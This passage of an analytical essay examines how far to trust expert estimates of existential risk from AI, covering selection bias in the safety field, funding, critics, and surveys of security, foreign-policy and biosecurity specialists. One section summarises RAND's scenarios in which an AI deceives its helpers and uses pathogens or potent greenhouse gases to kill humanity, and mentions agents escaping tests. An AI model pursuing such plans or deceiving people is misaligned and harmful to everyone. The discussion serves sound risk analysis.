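Another survey from about the same time had 75 respondents and a median of 10%, even though its question covered more routes to catastrophe, including misuse. Of the 43 respondents who named an employer, one worked at MIRI. The survey also offered 14 answers below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers look normal. So even among people who worked on the risk, the median could be 10% or 30% depending on whom the researchers asked and how.

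These surveys are dated, since their respondents answered before ChatGPT existed. But they show that even then, AI safety specialists disagreed too much for one meeting to represent their views.

### How a group can be both informed and selected

There are good reasons to listen to the people at the summit. Many of them have spent years on the subject and know the standard objections well. They also expect AI to advance quickly, and such forecasts have lately been more accurate than slower ones. The median attendee gave an even chance of AGI by 2033, with AGI defined as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people.

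But selection can produce a high median estimate without any of this knowledge. Suppose 1,000 students hear the case for AI risk and come away with different estimates. The more worried a student is, the more likely they are to choose a career in AI safety.

| Estimate of the risk | Students | Chance of joining the field | Number who join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 600 | 1 in 200 | 3 |
| 10% | 300 | 1 in 30 | 10 |
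| 30% | 100 | 1 in 5 | 20 |

The median is 1% among all the students but 30% among the 33 who join the field. Nobody changes their mind after joining. The 20 most worried students may have understood the argument better than everyone else, or they may have been more easily frightened. We can't learn which from the field's median, because it would be 30% in both cases.

The summit's organisers acknowledged that their sample probably leaned towards people who had already decided that these risks deserve dedicated work. One commenter on the results pointed out that people who think AGI is far away have less reason to become AI safety leaders, and that people who work on present-day harms often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to come. Another guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

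Another commenter listed five schools of thought that the summit's outlook left out. One was academic machine-learning researchers, and including more of them would probably have lowered the median. But the list also included MIRI and the campaigners for a pause in AI development, who would probably have raised it. An attendee replied that about half of the five had been decently represented. The summit was therefore missing people from both sides, although far more of the missing people are on the less worried side.

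Another complaint was that attendees had received memos by prominent members of the community before the poll. The organisers replied that many people had probably filled in the survey before reading them. The memos were mostly about which risks deserve more resources, so they give more reason to distrust the answers about priorities than to distrust the 25% figure.

### From a student club to a career

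34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026), an article on why college-age effective altruists are determined to rescue humanity from AI, describes an early stage of this selection. At the first general meeting of the University of Pennsylvania's revived effective altruism club, students talked about their career plans.

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, illustrate what may happen next with a hypothetical computer science student who cares about ethics. The student joins a student group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and finds online forums about the future of AI, where the discussions persuade the student to work on AI risk. The student takes a job building language models at a technology company and reads safety research on the same forums in the evenings. Ahmed and colleagues say this path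 is close to a real one.

People often do a fellowship between the student group and the job. Fellowships pay newcomers to do a few months of supervised research, and one summit respondent said most of them act as "internship programmes for the labs". The people who choose the fellows also influence who later answers surveys as a safety specialist.

Like most professions, AI safety recruits through clubs, mentors and internships, but many of its recruiters also see recruitment itself as a way to reduce the risk. *Now What*, a post by someone inside the field, calls this the "classic EA pyramid scheme argument", in which a person multiplies their own impact by bringing in "two other people like me". The post objects that if everyone did this, nobody would do the research. For someone judging the field's estimates, the bigger problem is that recruits who are "like me" may already share the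 recruiter's views. Some organisers have also worried that newcomers adopt the field's conclusion without having met strong counterarguments.

Much of the field's discussion also takes place outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem avoided academia's drawbacks but perhaps lost some of its strengths. One of those strengths is review by people who don't share the author's starting assumptions. Forums allow quick, blunt criticism, as the comments on the summit survey show, but it comes mostly from people who chose to join them.

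### The main funder and its money

A few donors pay for much of this work. The largest is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a running tally on an effective altruism forum, gives these figures for grants to AI safety:

| Funder | Gave in 2025 | Expected to give in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
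| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | nothing | $250 million |

Coefficient Giving supplied 82% of what these four funders gave in 2025, and will supply 59% in 2026 if the forecasts are right. Its share of all AI safety funding must be lower, because there are other donors. The tally may also count some money twice when one funder gives through another. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts its total giving for all causes at over $1 billion in 2025. If the bulletin is right, a little under two fifths of that went to AI safety.

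*Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026) argues that funding is too concentrated, and says that Coefficient Giving gives at least ten times as much to AI safety as almost any other donor. A researcher who loses its support may have few other funders to turn to.

New donors would make the field less dependent on Coefficient Giving but more dependent on AI companies. The Next Web reports an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together have about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Giving away a tenth of that in a year would provide $37 billion for all causes, compared with the roughly $7 billion Coefficient Giving has directed since 2014. Much of the money for scrutinising AI companies could then rise and fall with those companies' share prices.

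Katja Grace has responded to the suspicion that her survey of AI researchers was designed to please its funders. In the AI Impacts FAQ, she says that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to do anything dishonourable for it. Much of the money raised for the survey went to respondents, to encourage a wide range of people to answer. She thinks it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then feel obliged to reintroduce it.

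This is a good reply to the charge that funders buy results, but it doesn't address selection. A funder has no need to influence a researcher who already agrees with them. Funding can still change the balance of opinion in a field by keeping some people in it and leaving others to find different work.

Coefficient Giving has sometimes paid people who disagree with it. In 2023, when it was still called Open Philanthropy, it ran a contest for arguments that might change its views on how soon transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. The contest received 135 entries (Schukraft, 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). Open Philanthropy separately gave a $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for the report on its 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38%. That prize strongly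 suggests that the funder was not interested only in alarming estimates. Still, entrants to a contest know roughly what the judges believe, and Ahmed and colleagues count prize competitions among the practices that hold the AI safety community together.

### A shared culture

Ahmed and colleagues argue that effective altruists, people who study existential risk and AI safety researchers now form one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Besides prizes, they examine its online forums, career advice, AI forecasts and research papers. These practices reinforce each other. For example, a forecast that AGI is near can make a safety career look urgent, and people who take up that career then write papers and make forecasts of their own.

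This is a strong reason not to count the members' opinions as independent, but only a weak reason to think them wrong, because every specialist field, including physics, has a culture that newcomers absorb. The basic worry is also much older than the community, which Ahmed and colleagues date to the early 2000s. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1960 that "the dominance of the machine" was coming closer.

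### Values inside the definition

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp wrote their critique of the field, *Democratising Risk* (2021), while working at research centres on existential risk in Oxford and Cambridge. They call the field's most influential outlook the "techno-utopian approach". It combines three beliefs: that people could and perhaps should become something more than human, that the best future contains the greatest total well-being, and that the effects of our actions on the distant future usually matter most.

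These beliefs affect what counts as a catastrophe. In Bostrom's early definitions, humanity fails if it never reaches "technological maturity", the highest feasible level of control over nature. Cremer and Kemp point out that by this standard, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, in the same category as nuclear extinction. They think few people would agree with that classification. In a survey they cite, under a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of moral theories that includes utilitarianism.

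This problem appears in the summit survey. One respondent did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still shaped it, "even if humans as they exist today aren't around". Many people would call that future a catastrophe. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they said might not be a bad future. Unusual values can therefore lower an estimate as well as raise it, and readers can't tell which has happened from a single percentage. Asking only about extinction avoids most of this difficulty, because nearly everyone agrees on what extinction is and that it would be bad.

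Cremer and Kemp also criticise how the field estimates risk. Specialists in disasters and climate change study how a hazard interacts with people's exposure to it, weak points in society and the response. Researchers on existential risk, they say, have too often looked for "the one hazard to kill them all". This favours AI over climate change as the candidate, because decades of data limit speculation about warming, while nobody can rule out a speculative story about a machine that does not yet exist.

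That is a fair objection to ranking AI first on the basis of a story, but better methods might not produce a lower estimate. An AI that could never kill everyone by itself might still help turn a political crisis into a nuclear war, and an assessor who considers only direct attacks by AI would miss this.

Another of Cremer and Kemp's examples is Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, which ranked AI as the largest source of existential risk in the next 100 years. They say that Ord's estimate relied on a survey of machine-learning researchers, and they doubt the survey's value for this purpose. Anyone who cites Ord and a researcher survey as two separate warnings may therefore be counting some of the same opinions twice.

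They list grants from Open Philanthropy of more than $14 million to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Cremer worked, and $55 million to set up a security research centre in Washington. They also note that some of the wealthy donors who fund the work hold advisory positions. This is solid evidence of dependence on donors, but it does not show that the money changed anyone's estimate of the risk. Showing that would require, for instance, comparing researchers' estimates before and after they received a grant.

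Some of their criticism is now out of date. In 2021 they complained that the field preferred researching safe superintelligence to slowing AI down, and neglected the danger of authoritarian power. At the 2026 summit, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources to go to preventing people from using AI to seize power. When respondents chose which of 14 areas should get significantly more money, technical safety research came tenth, well behind advocacy and policy.

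### The argument about eugenics

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, attack the ideas behind AGI more fundamentally in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to a summary by DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, Gebru and Torres trace the values behind much of the effort to build AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement. They say the discriminatory attitudes of eugenics survive in the movement to build AGI, and that this movement harms marginalised groups and concentrates power while talking about "safety" and "benefiting humanity". They want researchers to build systems with a clear and limited purpose instead.

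Gebru and Torres's evidence is historical, and includes a line of descent from the nineteenth-century scientist Francis Galton, through two waves of eugenics, to modern transhumanism. It can explain why some people find AGI so attractive and whose interests they may overlook, but it can't show how likely a superintelligent system is to escape control. If they are right that an ideology drives companies to build AGI, that might be a reason for more concern, because people with a mission are harder to stop than people who only want a profit.

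The bundle also includes both people racing to build superintelligence and people who want governments to ban it, so their shared intellectual origins are a poor guide to what any of them thinks about the risk.

Where an argument came from generally doesn't settle whether it is true, but its origin matters more to readers who can't test it themselves. Someone who can follow the argument that an AI would resist being switched off can test it, whoever thought of it. But someone who can't follow it and relies on the 25% estimate is trusting the people who gave that estimate, so it matters a great deal how those people were selected.

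### What the wider field studies

A different reply is that critics mistake a small part of AI safety for the whole. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research, added papers that cite influential work or are cited by it, and narrowed nearly 2,800 results to 383 papers. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data that makes AI systems fail. Others covered monitoring, deliberate attacks on AI systems, and machines that take unsafe actions while learning. Only some discussed existential risk directly. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh compare most of this work to safety engineering in aviation or nuclear power.

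The search ended in November 2023 and left out forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place. Its terms also included "robust", which brings in many engineers who may never have thought of themselves as part of a safety movement. The review therefore refutes the claim that AI safety is only an ideology about the far future. But if most safety research is ordinary engineering, the 59 people at the summit on existential risk represent an even smaller part of the field.

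### Testing the critics in the same way

The critics also have their own careers, colleagues and commitments. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 into safety, ethics or a mixture, and looked at who wrote with whom. By this measure, ethics researchers are nearly as insular as safety researchers. Among people with at least two papers, 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' were with others in ethics. Both figures would have been around a quarter if researchers had chosen co-authors at random.

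The method exaggerates the division somewhat. Roytburg and Miller labelled authors by the keywords in their papers, so co-authors tend to get the same label because they share at least one paper. About half of the authors with two or more papers had written something that matched both lists of keywords. "Safety" here also includes much of the engineering that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh describe.

Rivalry between the two camps is well documented, because the critics discuss it openly. One common complaint, which Roytburg and Miller call the "distraction argument", is that attention to unlikely future disasters takes talent, money and publicity away from people whom AI is harming now. A researcher who has built a career on studying those present harms would lose some of all three if extinction became the main concern. That is evidence of a motive, but the claim that it lowers anyone's private estimate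 of extinction risk is only a supposition, as is the critics' claim that grants raise safety specialists' estimates.

Critics also choose where to publish. The papers by Ahmed and colleagues and by Gebru and Torres appeared in the same special issue of the journal *First Monday*. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* quotes the issue's editors, who wrote that what people can say in mainstream computer science "appears to be constrained by the power, wealth, and ideology" of a few industrialists. A paper that found the AI safety community's reasoning sound would not have fit well in that issue.

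Shazeda Ahmed has also taken a public position. According to the notes for the podcast episode *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, she says that the community is "propped up by its own spiral of reproduced urgency" and that much of it is rooted in American hostility to China. Readers should know that her study of the community's culture comes from an opponent of it, though this doesn't invalidate her research, any more than Evan Hubinger's warnings invalidate his.

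Money from technology fortunes also goes to researchers on more than one side. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, supported Kasirzadeh's part of the review.

Yann LeCun would find it awkward to warn that current AI methods could kill everyone, and academics who have said for years that those methods will fail may find it just as awkward. But LeCun has a company built on an alternative, and nobody has shown that most academic sceptics have a comparable stake. On the other side, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky would find it at least as awkward to decide that they were mistaken after publishing a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

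### Signs that a group has learned something

One way to tell whether specialists' views come from knowledge or selection is to find out what they believed before they joined the field. In the example of the 1,000 students, the most worried tenth of the class was already worried on the first day. If people learn something about the risk by working in the field, those who joined with an estimate of 1% should change their estimates too. Fellowships could ask applicants for an estimate and ask again two years later. They would have to include people who left, because anyone who stopped worrying would have less reason to stay. Neither the 2021 survey by the MIRI researcher nor the summit survey included a question about earlier views.

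Assessments of AI risk are especially informative when they come from people who entered the field for reasons other than fear of AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, for example, spent decades building neural networks before they became known for warning about them. Safety specialists' assessments are also especially informative when, after studying the problem for years, they conclude that it is smaller than they had thought.

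Changes of mind should also go in both directions. Someone who puts the risk at 20% and expects next year's evidence to move them either to 30% or to 10% must think the two equally likely:

0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 10% = 20%

Someone who puts the existential risk from AI at 20% but thinks they will probably raise that to 30% already has a reason to say more than 20% today. Bad news can raise everyone's estimates for a while, but a community whose members only ever become more worried, whatever happens, is probably not learning from events. The same is probably true of critics who find each new advance in AI unimpressive.

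It also helps when people publish results that contradict their own predictions. The MIRI researcher behind the 2021 survey had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would see more than a 10% chance that unsolved technical safety problems would drastically damage the future. On the closest survey question, only 58% did. The researcher published this result and said it cast doubt on the original claim.

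The most useful sign is a prediction that opponents accept in advance as a fair test. The summit's dates for AGI come close, since anyone can check in 2033 what AI can do, although people will argue about whether AI could do a job that no company has automated. These dates test the attendees' view of progress, not of danger. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 debate set a good example of a test for danger when they agreed that they would worry more if an independent evaluator found that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down.

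Someone on an effective altruism forum has proposed a test for people who now think an AI catastrophe could come within two or three years. If none has happened by November 2031, the writer expects them to start saying five or ten years, and later fifteen. Anyone who gives a short deadline could say now how much they will lower their estimate of the risk if the deadline passes without a catastrophe.

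## Asking specialists in other fields

AI safety specialists and their critics chose AI as their subject. Virologists, army officers and diplomats mostly didn't, so they are unlikely to have entered their fields because of a strong opinion about AI. They also know more than most AI researchers about the pathogens, weapons, computer networks, economies and governments that an AI would have to work through to kill people or take power from them.

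Few surveys have asked these specialists about AI, and the specialists who agree to take part often work on AI already.

### What 111 national security practitioners said

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, questioned 111 people between 30 April and 15 July 2026. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 87% of them had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. The participants included retired generals and former senior staff of the National Security Council. IST invited 350 people through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest others.

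More than 93% of respondents had engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% dealt with AI's risks and opportunities in their jobs. Only 15% named chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as an area of expertise. The survey is therefore better evidence about officials who handle AI policy than about the armed forces or intelligence agencies as a whole. As with AI Impacts, the size of the sample doesn't protect against bias, although retired general Jack Shanahan and IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, write in the foreword that it was meant to keep the group from being overly biased.

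IST ran the survey in partnership with the Future of Life Institute, which also supported it. The institute campaigns on AI risk and hosts a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. Two of the report's four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute, so the survey is not entirely independent of the forecasting panels.

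The survey's most alarming result was a median estimate of 33% for the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years, though the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. Yet a majority of respondents put the chance of extinction from AI within 50 years below 1%. Asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050, 26% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and most of the others put it below 5%.

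These answers are consistent if respondents interpreted "outside human control" broadly. An AI agent that escapes from a test and attacks another company's computers is temporarily outside human control, and OpenAI disclosed such an incident six days after the survey closed. Some respondents may have meant that humanity would lose control permanently, which could happen without anyone being killed. The question covers both temporary and permanent loss of control, so the 33% isn't an estimate of permanent disempowerment.

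### The 61% who put the risk at or above their own limit

IST also asked how much catastrophic risk society should accept in exchange for the benefits of leading in AI. The largest group, 35%, put the limit below 1%, while 12% put it at 20% or higher and 24% were too uncertain to name one. IST then compared each person's limit with their estimate of the risk. Only 56 of the 111 had given a concrete answer to both questions.

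| Estimated risk of catastrophe | Share of the 56 | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Above their own limit | 45% | 25 |
| In the same range as their limit | 16% | 9 |
| Below their limit | 39% | 22 |

The widely quoted 61% is the sum of the top two rows. Shanahan and Reiner call these people "a majority of respondents", but 34 people are 31% of the full sample. In an appendix heading, they also say that most experts place the risk *above* their own threshold, which is true of 45% of the 56. People in the middle row chose the same range for their estimate and their threshold, such as 1% to under 5%. Someone who estimates the risk at 1% and would accept 4% is therefore in that row, even though the risk is acceptable by their own standard.

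The 61% depends on how much risk people would accept as well as how much they expect. A person who puts the risk at 2% and would accept no more than 1% counts towards it, just like a person who puts the risk at 60% and would accept 50%. The result is good evidence that many of these practitioners think the present course is too dangerous, but it doesn't show that they are pessimistic about survival.

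IST's respondents seem less worried about mass death than the AI experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Those experts put the chance of an event that kills a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Such an event would kill about 80 times as many people as the 10 million IST asked about. When IST asked for the main threats from AI to US national security, 72% put deliberate misuse by adversaries in their top three, and 39% included people gradually ceding agency to AI.

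The two sets of opinions on computer security described here may already be out of date, because both predate companies' disclosures that their models had broken into real systems. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported that participants at a January event broadly agreed that attackers' use of AI had so far been "incremental, not transformative". Criminals still relied mainly on phishing, stolen passwords and known flaws. In IST's survey, 90% of those who answered the cybersecurity questions rated AI's ability to find and exploit software flaws a high or critical risk. The event participants were describing attacks so far, while the survey respondents were rating the danger.

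### A foreign-policy survey that never mentioned extinction

In almost the same weeks, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank and membership organisation, surveyed its members and people at partner institutes abroad. Brandt and Segal report 362 responses, 237 of them complete, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*. The questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, contains no question about extinction or mass death, so the results don't show whether foreign-policy experts fear an existential catastrophe or dismiss the possibility.

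The survey does help with the question of whether institutions would respond in time. More than 80% of respondents expected international rules on AI to be more fragmented than coherent in 2035, and only 5% expected domestic institutions such as courts and regulators to keep pace. Respondents also thought that putting AI into military systems makes war between great powers more likely. A study summarised in a newsletter from RAND, a US research organisation best known for its work on nuclear strategy, found that AI is unlikely to trigger a major war directly. It reasoned that leaders usually try to contain crises and that nuclear weapons deter them from attacking. Both could be right, since AI could make such a war more likely while the probability remains low.

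An error in CFR's summary for general readers makes the respondents sound gloomier than they were. Brandt and Segal write in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future* that more than 70% consider a serious AI accident the most likely trigger for change, and conclude that things will get worse before they get better. CFR had asked how each of seven events would affect governance if it happened, not how likely it was. More than 70% thought an accident would make the rules more coherent. This is fairly hopeful, because a catastrophe is less likely if governments act after the first serious accident.

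### RAND's attempt to find a way to kill everyone

In 2025 a RAND team made up of a physical scientist, an engineer and a mathematician examined whether an AI that wanted to exterminate humanity could do it. The physical scientist, Michael Vermeer, led the work and explains the reasoning in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely scattered. It then looked for a counterexample in nuclear war, disease and climate change. It did not ask whether an AI would try, and it did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

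The team expected that a nuclear attack by an AI might kill billions, but that some people would survive and perhaps rebuild. The world has a little over 12,000 warheads, too few to hit everyone directly or to irradiate all usable farmland. Even if an AI aimed them at the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed off the dinosaurs.

The team found disease harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. But they thought somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens that kills nearly everyone it infects, and that an AI could spread it around the world quickly. The main obstacle would be communities that cut themselves off, which the AI would have to reach in some other way.

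The climate scenario produced the least expected result. The team concluded that people could survive if ordinary warming accelerated, if necessary by moving towards the poles. However, industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries. A few hundred million tonnes of these gases, less than the weight of plastic people produce each year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. An AI would have to get the gases made without international monitors noticing.

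For any of these plans, the AI would need to adopt extinction as a goal, control the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep going after the people who maintain it had died. Vermeer says that an AI lacking any of the four would fail, but that someone could plausibly build one that has them all, perhaps by accident. The team gave no probability. It found that AI would have immense difficulty causing extinction, but could not rule out that it might do so through disease or potent greenhouse gases. This conclusion is more informative than the same one from people who expected it, because the team started out sceptical. However, the three team members were generalists, so their conclusion carries less weight than one from a panel of virologists and climate scientists would.

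News reports made the work sound more like an experiment. The Sociable described "three simulations" and said RAND had war-gamed the scenarios, while Vermeer describes a team working through what an AI would need.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, objected in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that a superintelligent AI wouldn't have to limit itself to three methods that people have thought of. It also argued that an AI could take control first and would then have unlimited time to kill people by any means. Conquerors seldom need to kill many people to take over. In 1940 the Netherlands, with 9 million inhabitants, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150, or about 0.01% of the population.

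The point about control is good, because RAND's question leaves out permanent disempowerment. The Dutch example is weaker. The Netherlands surrendered to a large army that had already invaded, so the number killed in Rotterdam is a poor measure of how much force the conquest took, and other countries ended the occupation five years later. A commenter also complained, fairly, that the reply gives no example of a fourth method, but failing to think of one isn't strong evidence that none exists.

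### What biologists expect from AI

Experts on disease have given more precise forecasts, but for much smaller disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose. The median estimate was 0.3%, and it rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a written test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

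Most of the experts thought AI would not reach that level until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025. A later study suggests that this does not mean these experts should now give 1.5%.

Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half of them could use the internet, and the other half could also use AI models from mid-2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict how many novices in each group would complete all three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

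| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist's prediction | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster's prediction | 8% | 16% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Experts in the earlier study underestimated how well AI would do on a written test, while those in the later study overestimated how much it would help novices in the lab. Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, even for novices working without AI, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard their work is to learn. But the percentages represent about five successes in one group and four in the other, far too few to rule out a moderate benefit from AI. Today's models are also much better than those of mid-2025.

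The result changed the forecasters' estimates only slightly. Before it came out, the median estimated chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more. Of the 65 who answered a second time, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and 9 raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a new trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median rose to 0.7%.

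If the yearly risk stayed constant from 2028 to 2100, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be

1 − (1 − yearly risk)^73

which is about 20% at 0.3% a year and 67% at 1.5%. These are serious risks, but Covid-19 killed millions, so the threshold of 100,000 deaths is low. An epidemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be about 8,000 times as deadly, and neither study asked about one.

The experts in the earlier study also expected precautions by governments and industry to reduce the risk from AI substantially. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus, they put the yearly risk at 1.25%. They lowered that estimate to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against misuse and the law required firms that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

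A forum post, *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*, points out that only 46 of about 1,500 invited experts completed the study. They were told in the invitation that it would take 5 to 15 hours, which must have put off many people with no special interest in the subject. The post's writer prefers a 2026 survey by Sabra and colleagues, whose respondents were slightly more concerned about natural pathogens than engineered ones. More than half of those invited to that survey answered, but that was only 13 people out of 25.

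The post also quotes estimates that twelve synthetic biology graduate students made in the 2022 tournament. By the end, they reportedly gave an engineered pathogen a 0.8% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and a 1% chance of causing extinction. Extinction is a kind of catastrophe, so it can't be the more likely of the two. Either the figures are wrong, different people answered the two questions, or some students contradicted themselves. Hardly anyone has surveyed virologists as a profession.

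### AI as normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case that society will cope. They draw on economic history. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, so they expect it to have large effects.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into a useful product and getting organisations to adopt it. Each stage has its own delays. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. They expect adoption to be slower still in hospitals, power grids and other places where mistakes are dangerous. Those delays would give people time to find faults.

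They also distinguish intelligence from power. A very capable AI can do little damage without access to money, machines or weapons, and people can restrict that access with methods that already protect computer systems and factories. An AI that misread its instructions disastrously would probably have failed in smaller ways first, and no sensible organisation would then put it in charge of anything important. They don't give a probability of extinction because they think such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy.

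Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that AI is spreading much faster than electricity did, because people can start using a chatbot without waiting for their employer to reorganise. In their scenario, the danger also arises early, inside an AI company that uses its own models to speed up its research, so slow adoption by hospitals and factories would not delay it.

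There is also evidence that institutions with dangerous equipment are not always cautious. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote the claim in the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Many of IST's respondents complained that the government is slow to buy and use new technology, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor. But a slow bureaucracy also delays the response to problems that adoption might cause, and some respondents said that no framework exists for acting on signs of a loss of control.

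Events since 2025 fit some of the essay's claims better than others. AI has so far had no large effect on employment or economic output, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. The break-ins during tests this summer also fit their view that failures will appear on a small scale first. But they predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events such as elections. That looks doubtful now that AI programs match the best human forecasters.

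In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint article with several of their opponents in the magazine *Asterisk*. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until what they called strong AGI arrived, and that strong AGI would *not* be normal if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. They disagreed about how soon that could happen. Citing "normal technology" as a reason to think superintelligence would be safe therefore goes further than Narayanan and Kapoor do.

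### Economists and philosophers

Narayanan and Kapoor use economists' ideas, but they can't speak for economists. Pollsters have asked economists about AI's effect on growth and jobs, but no large survey of economists seems to have asked specifically about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel comes closest. Economists were almost a quarter of its early members, but the institute's summary of the panel's catastrophe forecasts gives only one median for all the experts. Separate results for economists would be useful because much of the disagreement is about how fast AI could change the economy.

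Philosophers have shaped the debate about existential risk more than almost any other profession, but the best-known of them, such as Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, are hardly typical. The largest survey of the profession, the PhilPapers Survey of 2020, included a question on whether future AI systems could be conscious, but none on whether AI could destroy humanity. Müller and Bostrom's survey included 43 people from a philosophy conference, but their answers don't show what philosophers in general think now, because they answered more than a decade ago and had chosen to attend a meeting about AI.

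### China and poorer countries

IST's respondents were all based in the United States. CFR invited people from institutes around the world, but 84% of those who gave a location were in North America. Sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and North Africa, and South and South-East Asia each accounted for less than 1%. That is at most two people per region, since only 232 answered the optional questions about themselves, although the survey included several questions about the future of the Global South.

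Only about seven respondents, or 3%, came from East Asia and the Pacific, although the survey was largely about rivalry between the United States and China. The respondents were also old, with 41% aged 65 or over. In that age group, 32% expected a few actors to keep control of the most advanced AI, compared with 61% of those aged 35 to 49. A small majority of all respondents expected the technology to spread, but a different mix of ages could have reversed that result.

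The big surveys of AI researchers cover China better, because Chinese scientists publish at the leading conferences. AI Impacts found a higher median among people with a first degree from Asia, which is evidence that worry about AI extends beyond Californians and Oxford philosophers. But "Asia" combines China with India, Japan and many other countries, and it refers to where people studied, not where they live. Both AI Impacts and the University College London team built their lists from research published almost entirely in English, so they missed people who publish only in Chinese or whose work stays inside companies and ministries.

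Some leading Chinese scientists have given their views in public. At a meeting in Venice in September 2024, Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University in Beijing, joined Bengio and others in warning that losing control of AI could be catastrophic for all of humanity. Like the 2023 statement, the warning can't show how many colleagues disagree, but it makes it hard to describe the concern as purely Western.

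There is hardly any evidence on the views of researchers in low- and middle-income countries outside Asia, and no survey includes enough of them to show whether they are more or less worried than Americans. They may be more worried because their governments have less money for computer security and disease control, or less worried because other dangers are more immediate.

### How their answers compare with those of AI researchers

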